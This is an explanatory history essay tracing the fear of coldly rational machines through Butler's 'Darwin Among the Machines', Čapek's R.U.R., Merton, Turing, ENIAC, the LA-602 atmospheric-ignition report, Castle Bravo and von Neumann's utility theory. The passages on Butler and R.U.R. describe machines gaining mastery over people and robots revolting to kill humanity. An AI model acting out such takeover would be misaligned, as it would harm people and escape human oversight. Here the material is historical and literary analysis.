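# Mid-twentieth-century origins of the fear of coldly rational machines

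## What did people already fear about machines in the 1930s?

The fear of coldly rational machines is the worry that a machine could pursue the goal people gave it, efficiently and without malice, and do serious harm because the goal left something out. It took shape between the 1930s and the 1950s among a small group of scientists who built the first electronic computers, the atomic bomb and a mathematical theory of rational choice. The Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann worked on all three. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the best known of those who warned of the danger. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now work on a closely similar problem called AI alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

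"Cold rationality" here means choosing the best way to reach a stated goal while giving no weight to anything the goal leaves out. A foreman told only to raise output is coldly rational if he runs the boilers past their safe pressure to do it, even if he is not a cruel or unfeeling person. Writers of the 1930s and earlier did not group their worries under this label, which was applied later.

People had several fears about machines, which later accounts tend not to distinguish. Machines might rebel or more quietly take mastery from human beings, they might replace workers, or they might obey too literally. A rebellious machine stops doing what its owner wants, while a power loom that puts a weaver out of work does just what its owner wants. A machine that obeys too literally does what its owner said but not what the owner meant. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the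 discussion site Less Wrong, puts rebellion and literal obedience in a single sequence of early ideas about AI as a catastrophe. Literal obedience does not appear in it until 1947, with a short novel.

### Mastery and revolt

On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. He also wrote that people were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would one day serve machines as intellect had served mankind, and concluded that people were building their own successors.

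Butler's machines have no jealousy, avarice or evil passions. They don't massacre people but look after them about as well as people look after horses and dogs, because they still need someone to feed and repair them and to bring new machines into being. Humanity gradually loses its standing as more people spend their lives tending machinery. Even so, Butler ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He argues that anyone who objects that such a war is impossible has conceded that servitude to machines has already begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant this, because a letter that looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" is at least partly a joke.

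Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller translates *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise from a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. Its imaginary author says that he fears no existing machine, but he is frightened by how fast machines are changing, which is faster than any class of living beings ever has. He wants to destroy the most advanced machines at once, though he admits that they are harmless. He tells those who expect man's moral influence to keep machines in order that it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's "moral sense". That remark would fit into a discussion of AI today, but Butler's argument is about the danger of a rival species and never depends on an instruction being carried out too well.

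Readers in the 1930s could still find this material. The Press reprinted Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* on 5 December 1935. The English mathematician Alan Turing mentioned Butler's *Erewhon* in 1951 when he spoke of machines taking control.

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek gave the fear of revolt its best-known form in *R.U.R.*, which he wrote in 1920. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, the play opened in Prague early in 1921, reached New York in 1922 and came out in English in 1923. It introduced the word "robot", which Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, traces to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh in vats and spinning mills.

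In the 1923 English version of Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the coldest reasoning comes from the human characters. An engineer, young Rossum, observes that a man plays the piano, goes for walks and does much else that is useless for weaving or counting, so he designs a worker who does none of these things. In the factory manager's words, he "rejected everything that did not contribute directly to the progress of work". The resulting robots are perfectly docile. One, a typist, agrees without distress that she would let herself be cut to pieces.

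Trouble starts when Helena, the manager's wife, wants the robots to be more like people, and the factory's physiologist secretly alters the formula for a few hundred of them. One of the altered robots, Radius, smashes some statues and announces that he wants to be master over people. These few hundred supply the ringleaders of a world revolt. The robots therefore become dangerous as they become *less* like machines, which is close to the reverse of the fear of cold rationality. (Something of the old design survives. Their manifesto orders the death of every man and woman, the preservation of factories, railways and raw materials, and then a prompt return to work.)

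The play also has a second disaster, which no rebellion causes. By the second act, human births have stopped. The universities petition for limits on robot manufacture, but the shareholders refuse, and governments want more robots for their armies. The physiologist explains that no one dares to demand a halt because having robots do the work is so convenient. Čapek does describe unintended harm here, but it results from a mix of human interests, not from a robot misreading an order.

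Audiences paid more attention to the robots than to the shareholders. Seton Hill University quotes Čapek protesting to his London critics that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots". By 1930, Londoners were also calling automatic traffic signals robots, according to the etymological entry *robot / android*. *A “robot” should be chemical, not steel* (2024) describes a newspaper column of June 1935 in which Čapek complained that the public had turned his creatures into mechanisms. His complaint had little effect. The BBC televised the play in 1938, according to euRobotics' *100 years since ‘robot’ made its debut*, and by then most people thought of robots as metal.

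### Jobs, and the engineers' plan

In *R.U.R.*, one robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. When the builder Alquist remarks that all the workers in the world will be unemployed, the manager agrees but promises that goods will soon be almost free and drudgery will end. Ten years later, economists and politicians were arguing over both the predicted unemployment and the promised benefits.

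The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" in a 1930 essay, meaning the job losses that follow when labour-saving methods spread faster than employers find new uses for labour. Keynes thought the problem was temporary, as Akst (2013) stresses in *Automation Anxiety*, and expected his generation's grandchildren to live comfortably on a fifteen-hour working week. The standard reply to the fear was that new methods also create work. Akst finds an example of this reply in James Joyce's *Ulysses* (1922), where Leopold Bloom watches a man switching tram points by hand and wonders about an automatic device. Bloom reflects that the man would lose his job, but another fellow would get one making the invention.

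Much of the dispute during the Depression was about whether machines reduced employment overall or only cost particular workers their jobs. About one American worker in four had no job in 1933. Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT, argued in 1938 that technological unemployment was a myth for industry as a whole, though he granted that individual workers suffered it. His opponents could point to factories that were producing more goods with fewer workers. Both could be right, since total employment can rise while particular people and towns are ruined. The Depression was poor evidence against machinery, because American factories had mechanised quickly through the 1920s without mass unemployment, which arrived only when spending collapsed after 1929. Akst concludes that over the longer record jobs and technology mostly grew together, though many people lost their work along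 the way.

The technocracy movement drew a bolder conclusion from the same idle factories. In 1932 its leader, Howard Scott, worked with a group of engineers at Columbia University in New York who were surveying American industry, and technocracy dominated newspapers' economic coverage for a few months that winter. Scott held that industry could already supply everyone in North America, but that the price system prevented this because businesses restrict output when a glut would lower their profits. He proposed to abolish money and let engineers run production for the whole continent. They would measure the energy needed to make each product, and every adult would receive an equal share of energy certificates, which had to be spent on goods within a fixed period and could not be saved or lent. Columbia soon cut its ties with the movement. Reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering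 credentials, and public interest collapsed in 1933, although his organisation carried on.

This plan raises a problem that matters later, although it involves no thinking machine. Energy accounts can show which way of making a ton of steel uses the least energy, but not whether a town would be better off with the steel or with a hospital. An administrator who works only from the accounts has no place to record the town's opinion. The technocrats answered that if there were enough of everything, most hard choices between goods would disappear. That might be true for bread and cloth, but it isn't for land or people's time.

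### Merton's account of unforeseen results

People complained about plans with unintended results long before the Depression. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes the philosopher John Locke's argument against a legal cap on interest rates. Parliament would intend the cap to help borrowers, but lenders would find ways around it and charge borrowers for the trouble. Where people obeyed the law, less credit would be available. Such arguments lacked a general account of why purposeful action goes wrong. Robert K. Merton, a 26-year-old American sociologist, supplied one in December 1936 in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which Econlib calls the first complete analysis of the subject.

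Merton found five causes of unanticipated consequences, beginning with ignorance. Chopra, in *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*, quotes his remark that the most obvious limit on foresight is "the existing state of knowledge". Some of this ignorance is unavoidable, because many small causes interact in ways that no one can trace. (Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists such complexity as a separate cause.) Some of it is even sensible, because finding things out takes time, and a person who investigated every possible effect of every act would never act.

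Error comes next, and its most common source is habit. People repeat what has worked before without checking whether circumstances have changed.

The third cause is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person wants one result so much that he does not consider the other effects of his action. Merton saw that this can be rational in a narrow sense, since the action may be well chosen for its goal and still defeat other things the person values. This is the closest the article comes to cold rationality as defined above.

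People also sometimes act on basic values, doing what duty or faith requires and treating the consequences as irrelevant. Merton took his example from the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that devout Protestants worked hard and spent little because their religion told them to. They grew rich as a result, and their wealth gradually weakened their religious discipline.

Lastly, a public prediction can defeat itself. Karl Marx forecast that wealth would gather in fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Socialists preached the forecast, workers organised, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described.

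Merton insisted that an unforeseen result need not be bad. "Unanticipated" is also a narrower word than "unintended". For example, a factory owner who lights his furnace knowing that the smoke will blacken his neighbours' washing anticipates that result without intending it.

Merton was writing about people in society. His argument closely resembles the later warnings about computers, but the resemblance is no evidence that anyone drew on him. Giving an order is a purposeful action, and the person who gives it may be ignorant, mistaken, or so intent on one result that they ignore the others. The fear of literal obedience concerns a servant that, unlike a human one, cannot stop and ask when an order is going wrong. In 1936 no machine could yet follow instructions elaborate enough to make this fear pressing.

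### Machines that follow written rules

In 1936 Turing described a theoretical machine. His article "On Computable Numbers" addressed the question of whether there is a definite procedure for deciding if any given statement in a certain formal language can be proved. To answer it, he had to define exactly what a procedure is. He started with the work of a human "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations for a living, and broke it down into its smallest steps.

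Turing was left with a strip of tape divided into squares, a device that looks at one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The device is always in one of a fixed number of conditions. For each condition and each symbol the device might find, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which condition to enter next. Turing's first example has four conditions. Starting on a blank tape, the device prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square, and repeats this forever.

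He then showed that a single machine of this kind can do the work of all the others. Someone writes another machine's rule table on the tape in code, and the "universal" machine reads the code and carries out the steps, so a new task requires only new instructions. Turing also proved that no such machine can correctly determine, for every possible rule table, whether a machine following that table will ever print a given symbol. Many tables are easy to predict, like the one that prints 0 and 1, but no method works for all of them. A person can therefore know every rule a machine follows and still have no general way to work out what it will do, though Turing drew no moral about danger from this in 1936.

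A programmable electronic computer is, roughly, a machine that carries out any procedure people can spell out as instructions, by switching electric currents in parts that do not move. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, traces the line from the "analytic engine", a universal computer that Charles Babbage designed in about 1840, through Konrad Zuse's Z3 of 1941 and the American ENIAC of 1945 to the Manchester Mark I of 1949. Müller counts the Z3 among the electronic machines, but it ran on relays, which are switches with moving parts. Zuse built it in Berlin without knowing Turing's paper. ENIAC was electronic, with some 18,000 vacuum tubes, but its operators had to set switches and replug cables for each new problem, which could take days. The Manchester machine held its instructions in electronic memory along with its numbers, and so came much closer to Turing's universal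 machine.

Engineers were also already using feedback before the war, which means correcting an action by measuring the gap between the result so far and the result wanted. The usual example is a household thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when the room is at 18 and off when the room reaches 20. Unlike a timer, which would run the heating every morning even in a heatwave, a thermostat responds to the temperature that the heating has produced. This makes it look purposeful, and Wiener would later build a theory of purpose on loops of this kind. But a thermostat only compares two temperatures, so it will keep an empty house at 20 degrees all winter with a window open, however much fuel that takes.

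## How did the atomic bomb bring computers and unforeseen harm together?

The United States Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery firing tables, but the machine's first large job was a calculation for a hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann suggested the calculation. He was advising both the engineers building ENIAC in Philadelphia and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs.

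Los Alamos needed more arithmetic than people could comfortably do. During the war its staff used desk calculators and IBM machines that read numbers from punched cards. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis distrusted the IBM machines when they arrived, so he set up a race between them and people working the desk calculators. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the race convinced him to trust the machines because they kept going after the people got tired.

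### The first hydrogen-bomb calculation

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 worked by fission. A neutron, a particle with no electric charge, splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Fusion needs enormous heat because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only if they collide very fast.

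Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had wanted to build a fusion weapon, which he called the "Super", since 1942. His early plan was to use a fission bomb to heat one end of a large vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and let the burning travel along the vessel. Whether this would work depended on whether the burning deuterium heated the deuterium next to it faster than it lost heat.

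Metropolis and another physicist, Stanley Frankel, used ENIAC to study this question in December 1945, two months before the Army showed the machine to the public. ENIAC could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers in its electronic memory, so its operators had to feed intermediate results in and out on about a million punched cards. The physicists also left out much of the physics to make the problem fit. The results encouraged Teller, and participants at a Los Alamos conference in April 1946 concluded that the Super would probably work.

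That design would have failed. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the problem by hand and found that the fuel would be very hard to ignite. A fuller calculation on ENIAC later that year supported their finding. The first calculation had gone wrong mostly because the physicists had given the machine a simplified problem, and faster arithmetic would not have corrected that.

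### How the Monte Carlo method works

Ulam had meanwhile thought of another way to use a computer. He later recalled that the idea came to him while he was ill and playing solitaire. Working out the chance of winning mathematically was very hard, but he could estimate it by playing a hundred games and counting his wins. Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the idea to 1946 and credits von Neumann, Robert Richtmyer and Metropolis with developing it. Metropolis named the method Monte Carlo, after the casino.

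Neutrons in a bomb present a similar difficulty. Each one travels some distance, hits a nucleus and bounces off, is absorbed or causes a fission, and chance affects every step. The possible histories are too numerous to list, but a computer can simulate a sample of them.

In an example with invented numbers, a neutron in a lump of uranium has a 0.4 chance of causing a fission. Otherwise it leaks out or ends up in a nucleus that does not split. Each fission releases either two or three new neutrons, equally often, for an average of 2.5. The computer starts with one neutron and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.4, the neutron causes a fission, and the computer draws again to choose between two new neutrons and three. Otherwise, the computer stops following that neutron. It repeats this for each new neutron and keeps a count.

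In this simple case anyone can check the average by hand, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. Each neutron leads to one more on average, so the chain just sustains itself. A small error in the chance of fission can change the predicted result from almost nothing to an explosion. If the chance were 0.44, the average would be 1.1, and a thousand neutrons would become about 117,000 after fifty generations. If it were 0.36, the average would be 0.9, and only about five of the thousand would be left.

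The sample also has to be large, because six neutrons in ten produce nothing and the results vary widely. A run of 100 neutrons will typically miss the true average by about 0.13, enough to mistake a dying chain for a growing one, while a run of 10,000 will typically miss it by about 0.013. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the work, so the method was of limited use before electronic computers.

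In a real weapon, the chance of fission depends on the neutron's speed and the material it is in, rather than staying fixed at 0.4. The computer must also draw at random the distance to each collision and the direction of each bounce. Because all of these vary, a single multiplication can't give the answer.

Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* reconstructs the first computerised Monte Carlo run, which a team including Metropolis and John and Klara von Neumann carried out in April 1948, and argues that this was also the first time any computer ran a program written in the modern style. The team had converted ENIAC to a new control system, modelled on von Neumann's 1945 design for a later computer, which removed the need to replug cables. ENIAC in Action's *ENIAC Monte Carlo Poster* page lists the program's new features: it could take different paths depending on a result,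 repeat steps inside other repeated steps, and use one stretch of code from two different places.

The method's first runs, in 1948, simulated fission weapons, although Los Alamos National Laboratory describes its first use as tracing neutrons for the hydrogen bomb. Fusion calculations for Teller followed in a later series that ended in 1950. The hydrogen bomb made the method much more important. The historian of physics Peter Galison explains that fission researchers could study a controlled chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, but nobody could produce controlled fusion in a laboratory. The physicists therefore ran their trials on a computer and called these runs "experiments."

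When a physicist fires a beam of neutrons at lithium, every reaction that can happen will happen, including those the physicist has never heard of. A Monte Carlo program simulates only the reactions its programmers listed, at the rates they entered. If they left one out, simulating a million more neutrons will make the result more precise but won't correct the error.

### Princeton, Los Alamos and the Mike test

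ENIAC was soon too small for this work. By 1948 Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had decided that the laboratory needed its own electronic computer. Metropolis returned from the University of Chicago that year to lead its construction. He called it MANIAC, and it began running in 1952.

MANIAC closely followed the design of the computer that von Neumann's group was building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. The Princeton machine ran a hydrogen-bomb calculation around the clock for about two months in the summer of 1951, a year before its formal dedication. Von Neumann also wanted it for other science, above all weather forecasting, but the weapons problem came first.

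By then the physicists had a better design to calculate. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller worked out that radiation from a fission bomb could squeeze the fusion fuel before it burned, which would make it burn much more readily. The United States carried out the first full test of this idea on 1 November 1952, when it exploded a device called Mike at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. Mike released about 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT and several hundred times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

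Science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, describes Mike's three-mile-wide fireball and the destruction of the island of Elugelab. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who watched from more than 20 miles away, remembered the heat more than the blast. He recalled that with smaller bombs there was a flash and then it was over, but with Mike the heat "just kept coming".

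Mike also had an unforeseen and welcome result. Its debris, collected from coral and from the filters of an observation aircraft, contained two previously unknown elements, now named einsteinium and fermium. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how this discovery led astrophysicists to think about how exploding stars make heavy elements.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

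Teller had raised a far worse possibility ten years before Mike. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos. One of them was Hans Bethe, an authority on how fusion powers the sun. He told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan later published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The group was discussing whether the heat of a fission bomb could ignite deuterium when Teller asked about the air. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If each fusion heated the nitrogen around it enough to cause more fusions, one bomb might burn the whole atmosphere.

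Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to consult his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. (Ball dates this visit to July 1943. Bethe, and Wiescher and Langanke, date it to 1942, which fits better with a discussion that began at Berkeley before Los Alamos opened.) Compton later recalled concluding with Oppenheimer that they needed more experiments before they could rule out the danger. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". He remembered that Teller was quickly convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he returned.

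Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest version of the argument in August 1946, in a secret Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. Burning can spread through the atmosphere only if a patch of hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they calculated both rates at a range of temperatures and compared them.

To calculate the gain, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody had measured this, so they chose assumptions that would exaggerate the gain. In one version, they assumed that two nuclei always react when they touch, whatever their speed. They also assumed that every fusion releases as much energy as the most productive reaction, and that all of this energy stays where it is produced and helps keep the air hot.

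The energy loss was better understood than the energy gain. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and a fast electron gives off X-rays when a nucleus deflects it. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry the energy away. The loss was greater than the gain at every temperature that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered.

They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and it was their one worry. It shrank as the temperature rose, falling to about 1.6 just above 100 billion degrees. The air would still cool at that point, but loss would exceed gain by only 60 percent.

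That margin looks small, but the report's calculation had exaggerated the danger, and no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Energetic particles travel a long way through air before they give up their energy, so a small hot region would lose its energy to the air around it. By the report's figures, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram. The report also put the share of a bomb's energy available for this kind of heating at one percent at most.

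Teller wanted much bigger bombs, so the report had to cover those too. Wiescher and Langanke quote its abstract as saying that the dangerous temperatures would require bombs "which greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration", and they take this to mean that some danger remained for future weapons. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* prints the beginning of the abstract's next sentence, which deals with bombs that large. According to the report, electrons in a very large hot region would also lose energy to light passing through it, which would make a chain reaction impossible.

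The conclusion on the last page is more qualified than the abstract. The three authors called it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction would spread, but left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere with catastrophic results around the world.

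All of this came thirteen months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. The physicists at Trinity relied on Bethe's estimate and on further wartime work by Konopinski and Teller. Just before the test, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe took the offer as a joke to relieve the tension. When James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash much longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with the Super, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

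In March 1946, Percy Bridgman, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize that year, raised a broader objection. The Navy was preparing to explode an atomic bomb under water, and he worried about fusion in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that even the best intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in new territory. This objection is difficult to answer with a calculation, which covers only what someone has already imagined. But it would also apply to almost any new experiment, and it offers no way to tell the dangerous ones from the rest.

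Experiments later supported the theory. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who did the work, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the figures. The nuclei fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, while the safety factor was smallest at a temperature tens of thousands of times higher.

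The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, the second American weapons laboratory, used its computers in 1975 to recheck whether a nuclear explosion could set the air or sea burning. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported a simulated 375-megaton explosion in air whose nitrogen reacted far more easily than real nitrogen. The burning stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy. A simulated sea with more than a hundred times the natural share of deuterium did not keep burning either.

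### Where "three in a million" came from

According to many accounts of the episode, Compton agreed to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the physicists' estimate came out slightly lower. The source is an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after interviewing Compton.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account of her interview with Compton. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that the physicists had never calculated a probability. Ball suspects that much of the interview never took place, because many of the quotations attributed to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan gives Buck's figure of three in a million as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but this is probably a slip.

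LA-602 supports Bethe on this point. Its safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two rates of energy flow, and the report never converts it into odds. The report repeatedly exaggerates the danger to avoid estimating how likely each assumption was. Compton may still have mentioned three in a million to Buck to illustrate how small a risk he would accept, but the evidence does not support treating the figure as the result of a calculation.

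The three-in-a-million estimate has lasted partly because it gives people a way to argue about a frightening decision. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 deaths on average, not counting anyone not yet born. Von Neumann's theory of choice, published during the war, also deals with risk by weighing outcomes by their probabilities. But such a small probability also has to allow for mistakes in the physics. If one argument in a thousand of this kind contains a serious error, a single argument can't justify stating the risk in millionths.

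The scientists' public statements also became firmer. Soon after the war, as Time reported, Bethe told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller later wrote, in an account that Time's *National Affairs* summarised, that Konopinski had proved that a thermonuclear reaction could not spread "under any circumstances". By the 1970s Bethe was calling ignition "simply impossible". Better measurements justified some of this change, but LA-602 was still secret when Teller wrote, so his readers could not see that LA-602 called for more work.

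### Castle Bravo

Physicists badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trust territory. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the period, cites an April 1954 newspaper column that gave similar figures, with an expected yield of 4 to 6 megatons and a result of about 14. Bravo is still the largest nuclear explosion the United States has set off.

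Mike's fuel was liquid deuterium, which needed a refrigeration plant and could never have made a practical weapon. Bravo used lithium deuteride, which is solid. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the lighter kind of lithium, it splits the atom into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The bomb therefore makes part of its own fuel as it explodes.

Only about 40 percent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron and which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. That is roughly true with slow neutrons, but a hydrogen bomb produces huge numbers of fast ones. A fast neutron also breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving a neutron free to react again. The extra tritium fused and released still more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. Warrior Maven's *Those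 Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* calls this the "tritium bonus". It also quotes a sailor as saying that "many of us expected that we were witnessing the end of the world".

The explosion drew up crushed coral, made it radioactive and scattered it downwind. Within hours it was falling on inhabited islands whose people had received no warning. Over the next few days, more than 230 people, including 28 American servicemen, were evacuated from Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik atolls, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. A broader count puts the number of islanders overexposed to radiation at about 665. People on Rongelap suffered burns and hair loss, and many later developed thyroid disease. The Rongelap islanders returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the atoll was safe.

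The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The boat was outside the danger zone that the United States had announced, but Time's *The Atom*, published a few years later, described it as having come too close to the testing grounds. *The Atom* also reported that doctors were not sure that fallout had killed Kuboyama. The doubt was genuine, because he died with a liver disease that he may have caught from blood transfusions, although he needed the transfusions because of the radiation.

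The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) page notes that both the explosion and the fallout were far greater than scientists had predicted. These were separate mistakes. The military task force running the test based its fallout forecast on earlier tests, of which only Mike had been in the megaton range. Observers had accounted for only about 5 percent of Mike's debris, so the forecasters knew very little about where the rest had gone. The commanders also went ahead after the last wind forecasts had become less favourable. Even a 6-megaton explosion that morning might well have contaminated Rongelap, though less severely.

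### Why one calculation held up and the other did not

The difference probably had more to do with the kind of question than with care, though the physicists did check the danger to the whole planet again and again. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit to rule out ignition. Their conclusion would hold even if they had overestimated how readily nitrogen fuses by a factor of a thousand. Bravo's designers needed the actual yield, so they had to include every important reaction at about the right rate, and they had no margin to protect them if they missed one.

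In 1942, Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel across the country to discuss it, and good physicists worked on the question for years. Lithium-7 caused no similar alarm. Bravo's designers thought they understood this ingredient, but they could have discovered their mistake by measuring its reaction with fast neutrons more carefully. Merton's list of the causes of unforeseen results separated ignorance from error, and Bravo involved both, because the fallout forecasters lacked knowledge and the bomb's designers relied on a false assumption.

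Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 also left out what a bomb's neutrons would do to nitrogen. The neutrons turn some of it into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s weapons tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not weaken the paper's argument, because this reaction could not ignite anything. But even this successful calculation missed a lasting, worldwide effect on the atmosphere.

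Two cases can't show how often experts make such errors, but they make it hard to blame the errors on poor arithmetic, which is the part of the work that a computer improves. In both cases people decided which reactions to count, and a computer given the same list would have used it unchanged.

### "Technically so sweet"

In April 1954, six weeks after the Bravo test, a board began hearings on whether Oppenheimer could be trusted, and he had to explain how he had decided which considerations mattered. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, had already suspended his security clearance. The charges covered his past links with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientific advisers that recommended against a crash programme to build one, but President Truman ordered the work to go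 ahead.

Most of the advisers thought that a weapon with no limit on its size was morally wrong, and some feared an arms race. The advisers also doubted that anyone knew how to build it. Oliver Buckley, a former president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, objected only on the technical ground that there is no sense in starting production before knowing that there is something to produce.

On 16 April Oppenheimer told the board why he had later stopped objecting. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so it had been possible to argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. But the 1951 programme, with Ulam and Teller's new design, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", words Polenberg (2002) uses as a heading in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Oppenheimer said the remaining problem was the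 military, political and "humane" one of what to do with the weapon once they had it.

Oppenheimer's statement describes how opponents who had relied on a technical objection had a weaker case once that objection disappeared. People often quote it as a confession that scientists cannot resist a clever idea, but he had said something closer to that earlier in the hearing, when he remarked of the atomic bomb that people go ahead with something technically sweet and argue about its use only after they have succeeded. He also expressed moral doubts. Ball recounts that when the board asked when he had developed them, he answered, "When it became clear to me that we would use any weapon we had."

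Still, Oppenheimer's account is troubling, because a working design did nothing to weaken the moral objections of 1949 and if anything made them more urgent. The scientists he describes came close to cold rationality, since they solved the part of the problem they could state exactly and knowingly put off the rest. He also had a reason to tell it this way. He was defending himself before a hostile board, and it was safer to say that a better design had changed his mind than to insist that he had been right to oppose the hydrogen bomb.

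Oppenheimer's testimony did not save his security clearance, which the Atomic Energy Commission revoked in June 1954. The government had already published the hearing transcript with secret passages removed. The transcript became a best-seller, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, and his phrase "technically sweet" came into general use.

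## Why did the new theory of rational choice seem cold?

Ten years before Oppenheimer's hearing, von Neumann published a mathematical theory of how to choose when results are uncertain. He wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who had left Vienna for Princeton. They worked out when a number, which economists call a utility, can represent how strongly a person wants an outcome. They then used utilities to study choices whose results also depend on what other people choose, a field called game theory.

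### Putting numbers on preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure how much more a person wants one outcome than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose a woman prefers a concert to a film, and a film to an evening at home. She can either see the film for certain or take a gamble in which she goes to the concert if she wins and stays at home if she loses. If she finds the two options equally good when her chance of winning is 0.8, the film has a utility of 80 on a scale where the evening at home is 0 and the concert is 100.

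This works only if her preferences are orderly. Economists now usually state the requirements as four axioms, although the 1944 book arranged them differently and left one implicit. First, she must be able to compare any two prospects. Second, if she prefers the concert to the film and the film to staying at home, she must prefer the concert to staying at home. Third, if she ranks one outcome between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good to her as the middle one. Fourth, if she prefers the concert to the film, she must also prefer a coin toss between the concert and a meal to a coin toss between the film and the same meal.

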